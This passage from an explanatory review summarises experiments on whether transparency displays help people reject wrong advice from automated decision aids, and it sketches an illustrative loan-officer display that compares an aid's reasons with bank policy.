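With the fuller display, students accepted more right recommendations, which improved their discrimination (*d′*). They also made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Correct rejection did not change significantly. This null result is much stronger evidence than the one from Toronto, because students judged nearly 3,300 wrong recommendations with each display, so a large average improvement in correct rejection would almost certainly have shown up.

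The aid sometimes made a small mistake that did not affect its recommendation, so students had to work out whether an error mattered and could not reject every recommendation with a visible mistake.

Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected more wrong advice when the aid was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more right advice. Overall, confidence information had no significant effect on how well students told right advice from wrong.

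Results from similar experiments vary. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told people before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, fuller displays led people to reject wrong advice more often when reliability was low but did not prevent overreliance when it was high. This fits the idea that people check less carefully when errors are rare. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also describe an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

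In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an aid that recommended how to avoid collisions. They followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations with a transparent display and 51.3% without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 8 points lower to 26 points higher with the transparent display.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often participants checked advice, which they could do with a calculator if they paid a small penalty. When more money was at stake, participants used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice, but also reported more workload. A fuller display reduced calculator use and did not make decisions more accurate. The researchers consider this reduction a benefit because it saved time without reducing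 accuracy, but it also suggests that some people treated the display as a substitute for verification.

Removing the recommendation might make people examine the display more carefully. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compared the vehicle task with and without recommendations, using displays that sometimes contained wrong information. People were better at noticing wrong information without a recommendation, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. Extra information improved their choice of vehicle only when they had a recommendation.

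Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than a fixed display did.

### Showing the conditions before the recommendation

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) gave people information about the situation before any advice. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. They studied six charts of the planned descent, gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some first saw screens showing satellite positions, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. In one phase, 90 people worked with an aid that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather.

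Information about the conditions significantly affected how often people agreed with wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). Average agreement with them fell towards 40%, while agreement with right recommendations tended to rise. People reported more effort and mental demand, but not significantly more frustration.

This is one of the better results on wrong advice, but the screens helped participants considerably by giving them new evidence about the right answer, which feature weights and rules usually don't provide. The screens showed the weather, which determined when the aid failed. Participants also learned whether the aid classified the conditions as safe, and that classification was always correct.

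*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared showing people the task conditions with showing them a one-sentence explanation of the aid's recommendation. About 70% of final decisions were correct with neither, and about 80% with either or both. People took longer when they had more to read. Those who saw only the explanation switched to the aid's answer slightly more often than those who saw the conditions.

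The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers reused data from their earlier experiments for the groups that got no support or only the conditions, so they did not randomly assign all the participants at the same time. They also wrote the explanations so that wrong advice came with ambiguous or contradictory reasons, a clue that a real aid's explanations might not contain.

### A loan display with the bank's policy beside it

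A lending policy could give a loan officer an independent standard for checking an aid's reasons. The display below is untested and uses invented figures for the original loan applicant, whom the aid recommends refusing because of a 37% risk of default. Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse anyone with more than one missed payment, and anyone who earns €45,000 or less and has a debt ratio above 50%.

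| Feature | This applicant | Contribution to the risk | Aid's condition for refusal | Policy's condition for refusal | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45% | +15 points | At least 40% | Above 50% | **Aid is stricter** |
| Income | €42,000 | +4 points | At most €45,000 | At most €45,000 | None |
| Missed payments | 0 | −2 points | None | More than 1 | None |

The software marks a row if the applicant meets the aid's condition for refusal but not the policy's. It also marks any feature that the policy doesn't mention, and any breach of the policy when the aid recommends approval.

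Here the officer can see that the policy allows a debt ratio of 45%. The weights show that the model's departure from the policy matters, because an average debt ratio would have reduced the risk to 22%, below the 30% cut-off. The display would also mark the row for the applicant's district if the model used it and the explanation was faithful enough to include it.

The weights could also reveal an error that the rule leaves out. Take an applicant with an income of €80,000, a debt ratio of 20% and three missed payments. The model computes a risk of only 8%, and the aid recommends approval with this rule:

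IF income is at least €70,000 AND the debt ratio is at most 25%, THEN approve.

The rule does not include missed payments. In the table of weights, missed payments add 13 points to the risk, and the software marks their row because the policy allows only one.

The display would miss errors in the data. If an outdated credit file gave a debt ratio of 55% when the true figure was 28%, both the aid and the policy would favor refusal, and the software would mark nothing. The display would also miss facts that neither the model nor the policy uses, such as an applicant's job loss last week.

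Some marks would be false alarms, because the display checks only whether the aid's recommendations match the policy, not whether the applicant will repay. If people with debt ratios between 40% and 50% often default, the aid's stricter threshold may be better than the policy's, and an officer who follows the marks will reject good recommendations. If the bank allows no exceptions to its policy, it could program the aid to apply that policy.

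Officers might also take the absence of a mark as a sign that a recommendation is safe. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, people verified less advice when the display gave them more information. A loan officer who sees no marks may likewise be less inclined to ask whether the credit file is up to date.
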